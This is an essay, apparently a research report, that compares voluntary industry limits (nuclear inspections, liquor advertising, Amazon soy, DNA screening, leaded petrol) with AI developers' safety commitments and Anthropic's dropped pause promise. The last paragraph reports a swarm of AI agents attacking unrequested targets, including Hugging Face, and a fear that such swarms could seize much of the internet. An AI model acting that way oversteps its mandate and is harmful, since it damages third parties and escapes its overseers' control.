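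Some good grades do become public. The electrical workers' union IBEW announced that an Arkansas plant had received a 1, two years after the plant reportedly received a 3. But companies and unions have more reason to publicise a 1 than a 4, so the grades that become public make the industry look better than it is.

Secrecy becomes more of a problem if the government relies on INPO instead of doing its own checks. The NRC already leaves some oversight of training to INPO. In 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, described INPO's reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and defended plans for fewer government inspections by saying the industry has a strong safety culture.

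### Start-ups with no plants to lose

INPO covers every operator now, but that may not last. Dozens of companies, many of them started by technology entrepreneurs, want to build new kinds of reactor. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the NRC had not yet explained how it would oversee very small reactors.

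The established utilities joined INPO when they already had expensive plants that someone else's accident could close. A start-up that has never run a reactor has less to lose and has not seen how inspection can improve reliability, but its accident could still harm everyone else. INPO is now trying to attract these companies by arguing that its work helps the industry grow, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). It cannot force them to join, but insurers may have more influence because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

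## Why did other voluntary limits last or collapse?

A nuclear operator that ignores INPO risks its insurance and its licence. American distillers faced no such penalty for breaking their promise to keep liquor advertisements off the air, yet nearly all of them kept it for decades. Grain traders in Brazil refused soy from newly cleared Amazon land for almost 20 years, and companies that make DNA to order agreed to turn away dangerous requests. Unlike INPO's standards, these limits meant passing up business that a competitor could take.

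### The distillers' advertising ban

Distillers stopped advertising on radio in 1936 and on television in 1948, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Liquor industry ends era of responsible ads*. They gave up one way of winning customers, but they could still sell as much liquor as they liked and promote it elsewhere. They spent $87.8 million on advertising in the first half of 1996, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*.

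No documented history explains why distillers adopted their voluntary ban on liquor ads. Minnick's *Did You Know Liquor Ads Were Once Banned?* quotes an official of their trade association, the Distilled Spirits Council, who called the ban "an early version of corporate social responsibility", though the association has an interest in describing it that way. Distillers also had good reason not to provoke politicians, because Prohibition had ended only in 1933.

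The ban may also have saved the distillers money. Suppose two distillers each spend $10 million on commercials that only attract each other's customers. Their sales stay the same, and each would have kept the $10 million if neither had advertised. Either could gain for a while by advertising alone, but the other would see the commercials at once and respond, so a limit like this can last a long time without fines.

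But the ban did not cover beer or wine. If the same commercials also brought each distiller $15 million in profit from people who would otherwise drink beer, each would be $5 million better off advertising, even after the other responded. By 1996 liquor sales had been falling for 15 years. Supermarket News reported that the council wanted to stop the decline, and that a standard cocktail, a glass of wine and a bottle of beer all contain the same amount of alcohol. The equal alcohol content is a fair objection to a stricter rule for spirits, but it does not show that the ban caused the decline, because drinkers' tastes may have changed.

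Anyone with a television could spot a breach. Domecq, an importer, had advertised brandy on Spanish-language television over the years without ending the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*. Seagram, a much larger company whose Canadian parent also controlled the film studio MCA, advertised whisky on a cable channel in March 1996 and on an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas, that June. Seagram complained that the ban penalised spirits while beer and wine faced no restrictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1996).

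Politicians objected quickly. President Clinton urged distillers to keep the ban, and Congressman Kennedy proposed to make it law. The Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* recounts that in October the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began asking about Seagram commercials on four local stations. The FCC had no authority over liquor advertising, but it licensed the stations. In the Los Angeles Times' *TV Regulators Are Focusing on Liquor Ads by Seagram*, a lawyer said the FCC's questions could have a "chilling effect".

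Despite the threat, the council lifted the ban on 7 November 1996, and its president argued that the First Amendment protected liquor commercials. If the council had kept the ban, the other distillers would have stayed off the air while Seagram advertised. By April 1998, Seagram's commercials had run in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

British distillers had a similar voluntary ban, and it ended in much the same way. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that United Distillers submitted a script for a Bell's whisky commercial to the body that cleared television advertisements, and that the body then dropped its rule on the ban.

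In the United States, the national television networks kept refusing liquor commercials after the distillers dropped their own voluntary ban. Radio World reported that broadcasters feared a public backlash, which might lead Congress to ban all alcohol advertising, including the beer commercials they already sold. Despite that risk, about 400 local television stations and 2,000 radio stations accepted liquor commercials within five years. NBC became the first network to do so in December 2001, in a deal with the British company Diageo.

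NBC reversed its decision in March 2002. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials*, the House and Senate commerce committees had asked the network to reconsider or risk having to explain its policy at hearings. Political pressure worked on NBC after failing to stop Seagram, probably because NBC had more to lose. A law against all alcohol commercials would have ended the network's beer advertising, while Seagram had no broadcast advertising to protect.

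### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In 2006 Greenpeace campaigned against soy grown on cleared rainforest, and the companies that traded it faced boycotts. The traders that bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy responded with the Amazon Soy Moratorium. Its later version barred them from buying or financing soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July 2008. This was stricter than Brazilian law, which allows landowners in the Amazon to clear up to 20 percent of their property.

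The traders gave up little soy. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 9.7 million and 15 million hectares of land suitable for soy had lost its forest before the cutoff. Farmers planted there instead, often on former cattle pasture, and the area under soy in the Amazon more than tripled. So the traders could refuse soy from newly cleared land and still buy more every year. They also kept customers who might otherwise have boycotted them.

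Traders outside the soy moratorium could buy soy that its members refused. The moratorium's monitoring report, *Moratória da Soja* (2024), found 147,112 hectares of soy in breach in the 2020/21 season, or 2.5 percent of the Amazon's soy area. Since outsiders bought roughly a tenth of the crop, they could have bought all of this soy, but not easily much more. A farmer who cleared forest for soy therefore still risked having few buyers.

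Monitors found breaches by comparing satellite images with the government's register of farms. Member traders had to stop buying from any farm in breach, and independent auditors reviewed their supplier lists every year, according to the Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. The traders shared one monitoring system, which cost less than tracing every load separately and meant that a farm one member had to reject was off limits to all of them.

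### How much forest did it save?

Deforestation fell by 69 percent between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities monitored under the moratorium. But the government was also enforcing its own forest laws, so the fall alone does not show how much of it was due to the traders.

Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, tried to separate the moratorium's effect from that of other policies. They compared how clearing changed after 2006 on land suitable and unsuitable for soy, then compared that difference with the same difference outside the Amazon, where the moratorium did not apply. This cancels out the effect of any policy that slowed clearing everywhere, or equally on all Amazon land. They estimated that the moratorium prevented 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation in its first decade, with a margin of error of 9,000. The moratorium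 relied on public land registers and government satellite monitoring.

Some of that clearing probably moved elsewhere. *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation* (Villoria, Garrett and Carlson) estimates that displacement within Brazil cancels 43 to 50 percent of the deforestation avoided by the soy sector's existing and proposed policies. If the same share applied to the moratorium, it would have prevented a net 9,000 to 10,000 square kilometres of deforestation, approximately. Displacement could also distort the first estimate, because extra clearing outside the Amazon would make the Amazon look better by comparison.

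Soy growers, who wanted the moratorium ended, dispute that it had any benefit. They gave Brazil's Supreme Court a study by a Brazilian competition institute concluding that the moratorium had not reduced deforestation, but experts quoted in Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026) said the study's methods were flawed. On the other side, Rausch's co-authors include staff of WWF and Greenpeace, which helped to run the moratorium. The 2020 estimate is the most persuasive evidence, and even its lower end is a large area of forest, but it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

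### Why the traders left

The growers had not signed the moratorium, but they bore much of its cost, because it stopped most traders from buying soy grown on land the growers had cleared legally. The growers also had influence over state politicians. In 2024 Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, passed a law to withdraw tax breaks from companies whose environmental commitments were stricter than the law required. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

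Estimates of what the traders stood to lose differ widely. State auditors counted about 4.7 billion reais in tax breaks for grain traders between 2019 and 2024, according to The Star's *Soy trading firms to exit Amazon protection pact* (2025). The American companies ADM and Bunge received about 1.5 billion each, or roughly 250 million reais ($46 million) a year. The president of the Mato Grosso growers' association put the total for all companies in the agreement at 4 billion reais a year, about five times the auditors' average.

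Companies also had less to gain than before from staying in the moratorium. Europe, whose buyers had pressed for it, now takes less than 14 percent of Brazil's soy exports, according to the same growers' leader. China is the largest customer. The European Union has also weakened and delayed its law against imports linked to deforestation.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also took up a complaint from a congressional agriculture committee that the traders were acting together against farmers. In August 2025 CADE's investigators ordered the traders to stop sharing information about suppliers, volumes and prices, and to stop auditing compliance with the moratorium and publishing lists. On 30 September CADE's council upheld the order but postponed it to 1 January 2026 to allow time for talks.

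CADE worried that competitors who know one another's suppliers and sales volumes may compete less, even if they never discuss prices. But the moratorium's members needed some of that information, because they could not enforce a common ban without knowing which farms were in breach. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and just outside the area the moratorium covered. This is evidence against price-fixing, but it does not settle whether sharing the information was safe.

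The tax law is a better explanation for the withdrawal than the competition case. In November 2025 the Supreme Court suspended all court and administrative proceedings about the moratorium (Supremo Tribunal Federal, *ADI 7774 TPI / MT*, 2025), so CADE's case was on hold when the traders left. Their association, ABIOVE, announced its withdrawal in the first days of January 2026. It said individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax breaks, but by July the moratorium's website listed no companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

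On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional, but that states could deny tax breaks to companies that took part. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports that ABIOVE welcomed the decision while referring to the moratorium in the past tense, and that the Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any replacement. CADE then closed its investigation, MLex reported on 21 August (*Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). The traders may now lawfully agree to refuse the soy, but they would still lose money if they did. At the end of November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the moratorium as abandoned.

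Rausch and colleagues expect the moratorium's end to add 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, give or take about half, or an average of 1,400 square kilometres a year. No increase had appeared by mid-2026. Satellites recorded 1,295 square kilometres of clearing in the first six months, 38 percent less than a year earlier, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026). Six months is too short to test a ten-year forecast, and government enforcement may be hiding an effect. An Environment Ministry official said in January that deforestation could keep falling without the moratorium, though more slowly, if the government kept up its enforcement.

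### A faster exit by the banks

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted four years. Banks founded it in 2021 with United Nations support and promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. A member that refused to lend to an oil company could lose the business to any lender outside the alliance. Each bank set its own targets and reported its own progress, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a bank had turned down a loan it would otherwise have made.

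Republican politicians accused banks in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance of colluding against fossil-fuel companies. The six largest American banks left the alliance between December 2024 and January 2025, around the time Donald Trump returned to office, and several large banks elsewhere followed. The remaining members loosened the alliance's climate target in April 2025 and voted in October to close it.

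### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A customer could in principle order genetic material from a dangerous virus or bacterium, so in 2009 several leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to check each order and the customer placing it, and to refuse orders they cannot justify filling.

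Members lose very little revenue by refusing orders, because almost all customers are doing legitimate research. Their screening costs are mainly for software and for specialists who examine the orders it flags, most of which are harmless. If screening adds $10 to a $500 order, it raises the price by 2 percent. If cheaper technology cuts the price of the order to $100 but screening still costs $10, it adds 10 percent. A company that doesn't screen can charge less and deliver sooner, and its advantage grows as DNA gets cheaper.

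Membership has been attractive anyway, partly because of pressure from the biggest buyers of DNA. Loke reports in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* that large pharmaceutical companies pressed manufacturers to screen because their own reputations would suffer if a supplier helped someone make a weapon. They could take their orders elsewhere if a manufacturer refused. It also helped that only a few manufacturers had to agree, since four of them controlled 80 percent of the market.

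Loke thinks the threat of regulation probably contributed. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States passed laws on dangerous biological materials, and manufacturers could expect more laws to follow. This explanation is plausible but rests on a short survey. Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 possible cases of self-governance before choosing six to examine further, and warns against drawing firm conclusions about causes from so few cases.

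Even very wide coverage may not be enough for this kind of limit. Traders buying 90 percent of the Amazon's soy can make clearing forest less profitable by refusing a farmer's crop. But if the companies selling 80 percent of the world's synthetic DNA refuse a dangerous order, the customer needs only one other supplier to accept it. An honest laboratory might choose a non-member for its price, but someone planning harm would choose it because it does not check orders.

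Breaches are also much harder to see than a whisky commercial or a new soy field. Orders are confidential, and a company that skips a check ships the same product as one that runs it. Outsiders can place test orders to see which companies fill them, but otherwise they may learn of a failure only after someone has misused the DNA.

Governments have done less than they could to close these gaps. After the companies agreed on their standards, the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance that Loke found weaker than either of the two private standards then in use. In 2024 the White House planned to require federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. Non-members would have lost some of their best customers.

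In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that plan within 90 days. The order did not reject screening, but the deadline passed without a replacement. So at the start of 2026, no federal law required all American manufacturers to screen. In December 2025 the European Commission had proposed a compulsory system, but it still needed the approval of the European Parliament and member governments.

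### One large defector, outside rivals and hostile politicians

A limit can survive a small firm's defection more easily than a large one's. Domecq's brandy commercials took few customers from other distillers, while a national campaign by Seagram could have taken many. But Seagram's defection may only have hastened the end, because beer had already given every distiller a reason to advertise. The tax law hit all the soy traders on the same day, and most left together through their association rather than following one large firm. DNA screening is vulnerable to a large firm's defection because so few companies supply most of the market. If one of the largest stopped screening, customers who wanted faster delivery could switch to a well-known supplier instead of having to trust an obscure one.

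Competitors outside a voluntary limit can make it expensive for members to keep, or they can defeat its purpose. Brewers made the distillers' restraint expensive, but distillers could still keep it. A DNA company outside the consortium can defeat the purpose of screening even if it takes hardly any sales from members. Soy traders outside the moratorium did neither on a large scale while it lasted, because members had plenty of permitted soy to buy and most farmers needed to sell to members.

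Political support can also turn into opposition. Brazil's federal government endorsed the moratorium and defended it in court, while a Mato Grosso law made it costly to keep. Foreign governments can put pressure on such laws. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law in a decision that laid the legal basis for a 25 percent tariff on Brazil. But the tariff would fall on the whole country, while a trader that rejoined the moratorium would itself lose a tax break.

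## Which conditions separate adoption from refusal?

Every industry described so far accepted some limit, even if some later dropped theirs. These cases alone can't show which conditions matter, because firms that refused limits may have faced the same conditions. The makers of leaded petrol and cigarettes refused for decades, despite growing evidence that their products harmed people.

### Leaded petrol

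In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", a fault that kept them inefficient. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey turned it into a petrol additive. Lead was a known poison, and the companies could have used alcohol instead. The Nation (2000) recounts that two months before the discovery, Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol and praised its "tremendous advantages". But anyone could distil alcohol, so it presumably promised the companies less profit than an additive they controlled.

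In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public noticed (*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). No federal agency had clear authority to stop its use until 1970. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe how the industry delayed limits on lead for 50 years. It paid for most of the research on lead's health effects, restricted what scientists could publish, and blamed factory workers' poisoning on their own careless habits. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the EPA's first health-based limit on lead in petrol, so they are not neutral.

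General Motors changed its position before the makers of the lead additive did. It sold its share of the additive business in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that new models would have catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but stop working if the fuel contains lead. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages to an average of half a gram per gallon. DuPont, which still sold the additive, sued, as did three other manufacturers and a refiners' association. They argued that the law required proof of actual harm rather than a significant risk of it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the argument by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

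Witnesses at the EPA's hearings had warned that the limit would endanger as many as 50 refineries. According to Bridbord and Hanson, one small, old refinery closed, purportedly because of the rules.

As sales fell in the United States and Europe, the remaining makers of lead additives marketed their product harder in poorer countries. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* (Wilson and Horrocks, 2008) partly attributes New Zealand's delay in removing lead until 1996 to lobbying by the British supplier Associated Octel. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol. The last service stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

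### Cigarettes

In January 1954 American tobacco companies published a newspaper statement that disputed the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer and promised to fund research. Ten years later the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused the disease in men. Within months the companies announced an advertising code that restricted health claims and advertising aimed at young people. They appointed an outside administrator who could fine a company up to $100,000. The companies kept contesting the evidence, and the code did not limit how many cigarettes they could sell.

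In 1969 the cigarette companies offered to stop all advertising on television and radio if Congress protected them from antitrust claims. By then, stations that carried cigarette commercials also had to broadcast anti-smoking messages, so the companies stood to gain from withdrawing together. They would also save on advertising, as the distillers may have done. Congress banned the commercials starting in January 1971.

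### The cases side by side

The table scores each adopter for the period when its limit was in force or under negotiation. For leaded petrol and cigarettes, the scores describe a hypothetical agreement to sell less before any law required it.

| Case | Replacement profit | Outside threat | Shared reputation | Coverage of rivals | Checkable limit | Penalty for breach | Lawful agreement | Adopted? | Kept? | Sales given up? |
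|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Present | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Present | Present | Yes | Yes | Yes, partly replaced |
| HFCs | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Partial | Present | Present | Yes | Partly | Yes, with replacements |
| Responsible Care, before compulsory audits | Absent | Present | Present | Partial | Absent | Absent | Partial | Yes | Partly | Hardly any |
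| INPO | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Yes | Mostly | Hardly any |
| Liquor advertising | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Absent | Present | Yes | Until 1996 | Unclear |
| Amazon soy | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Partial | Partial | Yes | Until 2026 | Hardly any |
| DNA synthesis | Absent | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Yes | Unclear | Hardly any |
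| Leaded petrol | Absent | Partial | Partial | Partial | Present | Absent | Absent | No | – | Only under law |
| Cigarettes | Absent | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Advertising code only | – | None voluntarily |

Some of these scores need explaining. Soy traders had no new product, but they could earn much the same money by selling soy from land cleared earlier. The threat to leaded petrol is scored as partial because it became serious only after 1970. Cigarettes score well on coverage and checking because a handful of companies sold nearly all American cigarettes and the government taxed every pack.

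Firms have no reason to set a fine for breaking a limit they have not agreed to, so the lack of penalties among leaded petrol and cigarette companies does not help explain why they refused limits.

### One company, several answers

DuPont is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because it sold the same CFCs before and after it changed its position. It resisted regulation in the mid-1970s, when the threat was real but it had no substitute ready to sell. In the early 1980s it had candidate substitutes, but it dropped them when regulation was no longer a serious threat. It backed a limit on CFCs only in 1986, when the threat returned along with the prospect of a treaty that would create a market for substitutes.

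DuPont's conduct over lead is consistent with this. In the 1970s it challenged a binding rule on lead additives in court. As far as the record shows, it had no profitable replacement for them.

Neither the threat of regulation nor a possible substitute for CFCs was enough on its own to win DuPont's support, but the combination seems to have mattered. Other things also changed between 1980 and 1986. For example, the ozone hole was discovered, and DuPont revised its estimate of how fast CFC production would grow. We can't separate the effects of these changes from those of the threat and the treaty by comparing the two years.

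### What the comparison supports

No industry in the table gave up a main product unless it could profit from a replacement or the law forced it to. CFC and HFC producers had both reasons, so their cases don't show whether one would have been enough. The foam-packaging makers dropped CFCs before the law required it, but they were changing an ingredient and kept selling the same boxes.

Firms can profit from selling less if restraint makes what they still sell cheaper to produce. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a Tuck School of Business article by Andrew King, describes lobster fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who accepted lower catch limits and earned more. The lobsters they left in the sea produced more eggs, and later catches took less work. A lead additive maker would not have benefited in this way from selling less.

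An outside threat was at least partly present in all nine cases, including the two refusals. It is therefore a better explanation of why an industry responds than of how it responds. Chemical companies responded with management codes, tobacco companies with an advertising code, and additive makers with lawsuits. A firm under threat has reason to choose the cheapest response that might work, and selling less will rarely be that response.

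The evidence on outside checks is more complicated. Responsible Care did not measurably reduce pollution while companies assessed themselves, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership reduced serious accidents in the same years. This is the only measured improvement in the table under a standard without outside checks. It may be because accidents cost a company money whether or not anyone inspects it. The distillers' ban had no auditors either, and it plainly kept most liquor commercials off the air, but breaches were easy to see.

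King argues that Responsible Care improved once its leaders introduced outside verification and a way to discipline members. He credits his own research with prompting these reforms. One piece of evidence for the improvement is a study he co-wrote, which found that members were more likely than before to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. That study appeared in 2005, the year the certification requirement took effect, so its data provide little evidence of what certification achieved. The later finding that members cut pollution faster after certification began is better evidence.

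Outside checks matter most for the firms least likely to keep their commitments. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through on commitments to regulate themselves. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement backed by penalties.

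Penalties were not always necessary, though. The distillers kept their ban for decades without any fines, perhaps because it saved them money. Soy traders mostly relied on audits and shared lists. In both cases restraint cost little for most of the period, and the limits collapsed after restraint became more expensive. INPO had much stronger penalties and has lasted since 1979, but it has never asked its members to accept a permanent cut in output.

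### How far to trust the table

Seven conditions with three possible scores each can combine in 2,187 ways, but the table has only nine cases. No statistical method could isolate the effect of one condition from so few cases.

The conditions also tend to occur together. The Montreal Protocol covered DuPont's rivals, made evasion costly and removed the antitrust problem at the same time. DuPont's profit from replacement chemicals also depended on the treaty. We can say the combination worked, but not which parts of it were necessary.

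Studying only famous cases creates a larger problem. Suppose 1,000 industries face a credible threat of regulation and ten adopt a standard. A researcher who studies only those ten will find a threat in every case and may conclude that threats produce standards, although 99 percent of the threatened industries did nothing. Nash found that about seven of the thousands of American trade associations had environmental codes, which suggests that refusal, or simple inaction, is the normal outcome.

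Including two refusals, leaded petrol and cigarettes, only partly corrects the bias toward famous cases, because both are famous for the enormous harm they did and for how long their makers resisted. Most industries that never adopted a standard left no comparable record. Some may have had profitable replacements and faced credible threats but still done nothing, and a few such cases would considerably weaken the patterns above.

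The scores also depend on judgement, and the scorer already knows the outcomes. This could lead the scorer to call a threat credible because firms acted on it, or a limit hard to check because firms broke it. If soy traders were scored "absent" for replacement profit because they had no new product to sell, the table would include a long-lived product limit without replacement profit. Lawful agreement counts as present for liquor mainly because no antitrust case helped end the ban.

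Responsible Care and DuPont illustrate these conditions well, but they are not an independent test of them. Researchers developed the theory of shared reputation partly by studying Responsible Care, and DuPont is a standard example of firms that profit from a rule. Cases that played no part in forming the theories are a fairer test. DNA synthesis is one, but the evidence on it is thin.

### Two other sets of conditions

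Loke searched for technology fields that had governed themselves and identified five factors that made such efforts more likely:

- a risk that people could readily see
- the prospect of government action
- a small field
- support from gatekeepers, such as journals or large customers
- support from respected scientists

The two most successful efforts came from scientists. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded colleagues to withhold nuclear research that might have helped Germany. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms.

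Several of these factors overlap with the seven conditions. The prospect of government action is an outside threat, a small field makes it easier for a standard to cover rivals, and a journal that refuses to publish a paper imposes a penalty. Replacement profit is missing from Loke's list, probably because the physicists and biologists risked losing laboratory time or credit for a discovery rather than sales. Loke also looked for efforts with minimal government involvement, which would exclude the limits on CFCs and HFCs, the two cases where companies gave up the most sales.

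Support from respected scientists is not among the seven conditions, although scientists clearly influenced the CFC negotiations. Scientists can also oppose a limit. When the EPA first proposed its lead limit, Hanson struggled to find scientists who would publicly endorse it, because many believed that lead in petrol was harmless and cited numerous studies, most of which favoured the industry. Scientists' support for a limit therefore depends partly on who paid for the research.

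Loke also found that governments usually took over after scientists or companies made the first rules. The United States wrote nuclear secrecy into law in 1946, and the National Institutes of Health made the Asilomar recommendations a condition of funding. Law did more to sustain these limits than to start them. The comparison of industries would not have shown this, because governments were involved in the CFC and HFC limits from the beginning.

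King instead asked what makes an existing programme effective. Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* lists four requirements from his work: credible sanctions, outside verification, open information and sophisticated stakeholders, meaning customers, regulators or campaigners who can tell a good programme from a bad one. In his own article, King also calls for a forum where members can revise the rules. Neither list includes profit, since the firms have already joined. King's requirements are therefore a better guide to whether firms will keep a standard than to whether they will adopt one.

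INPO fits poorly with the requirement of open information, because it hides its grades from the public yet is probably the strictest programme in the table. Rival chief executives do see the grades, the industry's insurer uses them to set premiums, and the federal regulator hears about serious problems. Perhaps someone with the power to punish a company needs to know how it is performing, but the public does not.

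In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) also finds support for sanctions in a study he conducted with Nash. The study compared four trade-association programmes using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles and paper. At least one programme tended to attract more polluting firms, while another tended to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided attracting heavy polluters had a record of expelling members who broke the rules. With only four programmes, that difference could have another cause, but it is what we would expect if the threat of expulsion deters firms that want a programme's good reputation without the expense of following its rules.

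## What limits have AI developers accepted, and have they kept them?

AI developers have made many promises to limit their own conduct since 2023. Most concern what they disclose and how they work. Chemical companies and nuclear operators lost few sales by accepting limits of this kind. A few of the AI developers' promises concern which models they sell or how fast they build better ones.

| What the promise limits | Examples from AI developers | Could it cost sales? |
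|---|---|---|
| What a company keeps to itself | Publishing a model's risks; giving outside evaluators access | Rarely |
| How it works | Testing models before release; hiring auditors; guarding models against theft | Only if the work delays a release or a test fails |
| Which products it sells | Withholding a model; selling it only to approved customers | Yes |
| How much it makes, or how fast | Pausing training until safeguards are ready; improving models more slowly | Yes, probably the most |

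A promise to test a model can become a limit on sales if the model fails. The company then has to hold it back, fix it or sell it anyway, and the promise doesn't specify which. If the model passes, the company pays only for the testing.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing models before release, reporting publicly on what the models could do, and protecting the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies joined over the following year. None of the commitments required a company to build models more slowly.

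*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the commitments, using what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

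These scores measure disclosure, so they may understate what companies did. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, just like one that leaves them exposed, and companies have some reason to keep security measures secret. But outsiders cannot tell the two companies apart, and Responsible Care had the same problem before it had auditors.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, made a second set of promises that went further. They agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. This could in principle keep a company from developing or releasing its best product, but each company defines its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. By December 2025, 12 companies had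 published frameworks, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In most safety frameworks, the company promises that if a model can do something dangerous, it will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. Suppose tests show that a new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and the filters needed to block such requests are three months away. If the model would bring in an extra $500 million a month, keeping the promise would cost $1.5 billion, plus whatever the company loses to rivals in the meantime.

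Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company acknowledged at the time that the policy implied a temporary pause in training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. As far as the public record shows, it never had to pause training for this reason.

Anthropic changed some of the details before it changed the central promise. In 2023 it committed to defining its next tier of safeguards before training models that needed the current tier, but it later dropped that commitment. Critics noticed when the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's list of revisions did not highlight the change, although a linked document marked it.

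The third version of Anthropic's policy, issued in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separated the measures the company would take whatever its competitors did from those it recommended for the whole industry. The company replaced fixed requirements for future models with a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. It still expected to delay development in some circumstances, mainly while it had a significant lead over its competitors.

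Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a single company probably could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place by itself. It also argued that the world could become less safe if one company paused alone. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the change, summarises the argument as being that less careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would be less able to do safety research on the most capable models.

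The strength of this argument depends on the company's lead. A three-month pause would leave a developer that is eight months ahead with a five-month lead, but would put one that is only one month ahead two months behind. Anthropic's exception for when it has a significant lead fits this reasoning, but the company itself judges when it has one.

Defenders of the revision say the promises could be useful without being unbreakable. *responsible scaling policy v3*, an essay that takes this view, argues that lawmakers find it easier to require a safeguard that many companies already use or publicly support. Voluntary practices would be a minimum for regulation to build on if politicians became serious about AI risk, and might be the best available if they did not.

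California's law on frontier models offers some support for this view, since it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as several already did. But lawmakers did not copy the pause, which some critics of voluntary policies had expected. These critics argue that companies will readily collect and publish information about risk because doing so does not stop them from training and selling more powerful models.

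*The Voluntary Brake* calls Anthropic's argument serious but says it "proves less than it first appears to prove". The paper argues that if a careful company cannot justify stopping alone, that is a reason not to leave the decision to companies. The argument and the criticism are compatible. Anthropic may have been right that pausing alone would achieve little, but if so, its earlier promise protected the public less than it seemed to.

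### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, seven months after Anthropic stopped promising to pause on its own, its chief executive called on all AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wrote that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so.

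Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. Since about the summer, AI systems had been doing more of the work of building their successors, which could make progress too fast for anyone to control. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

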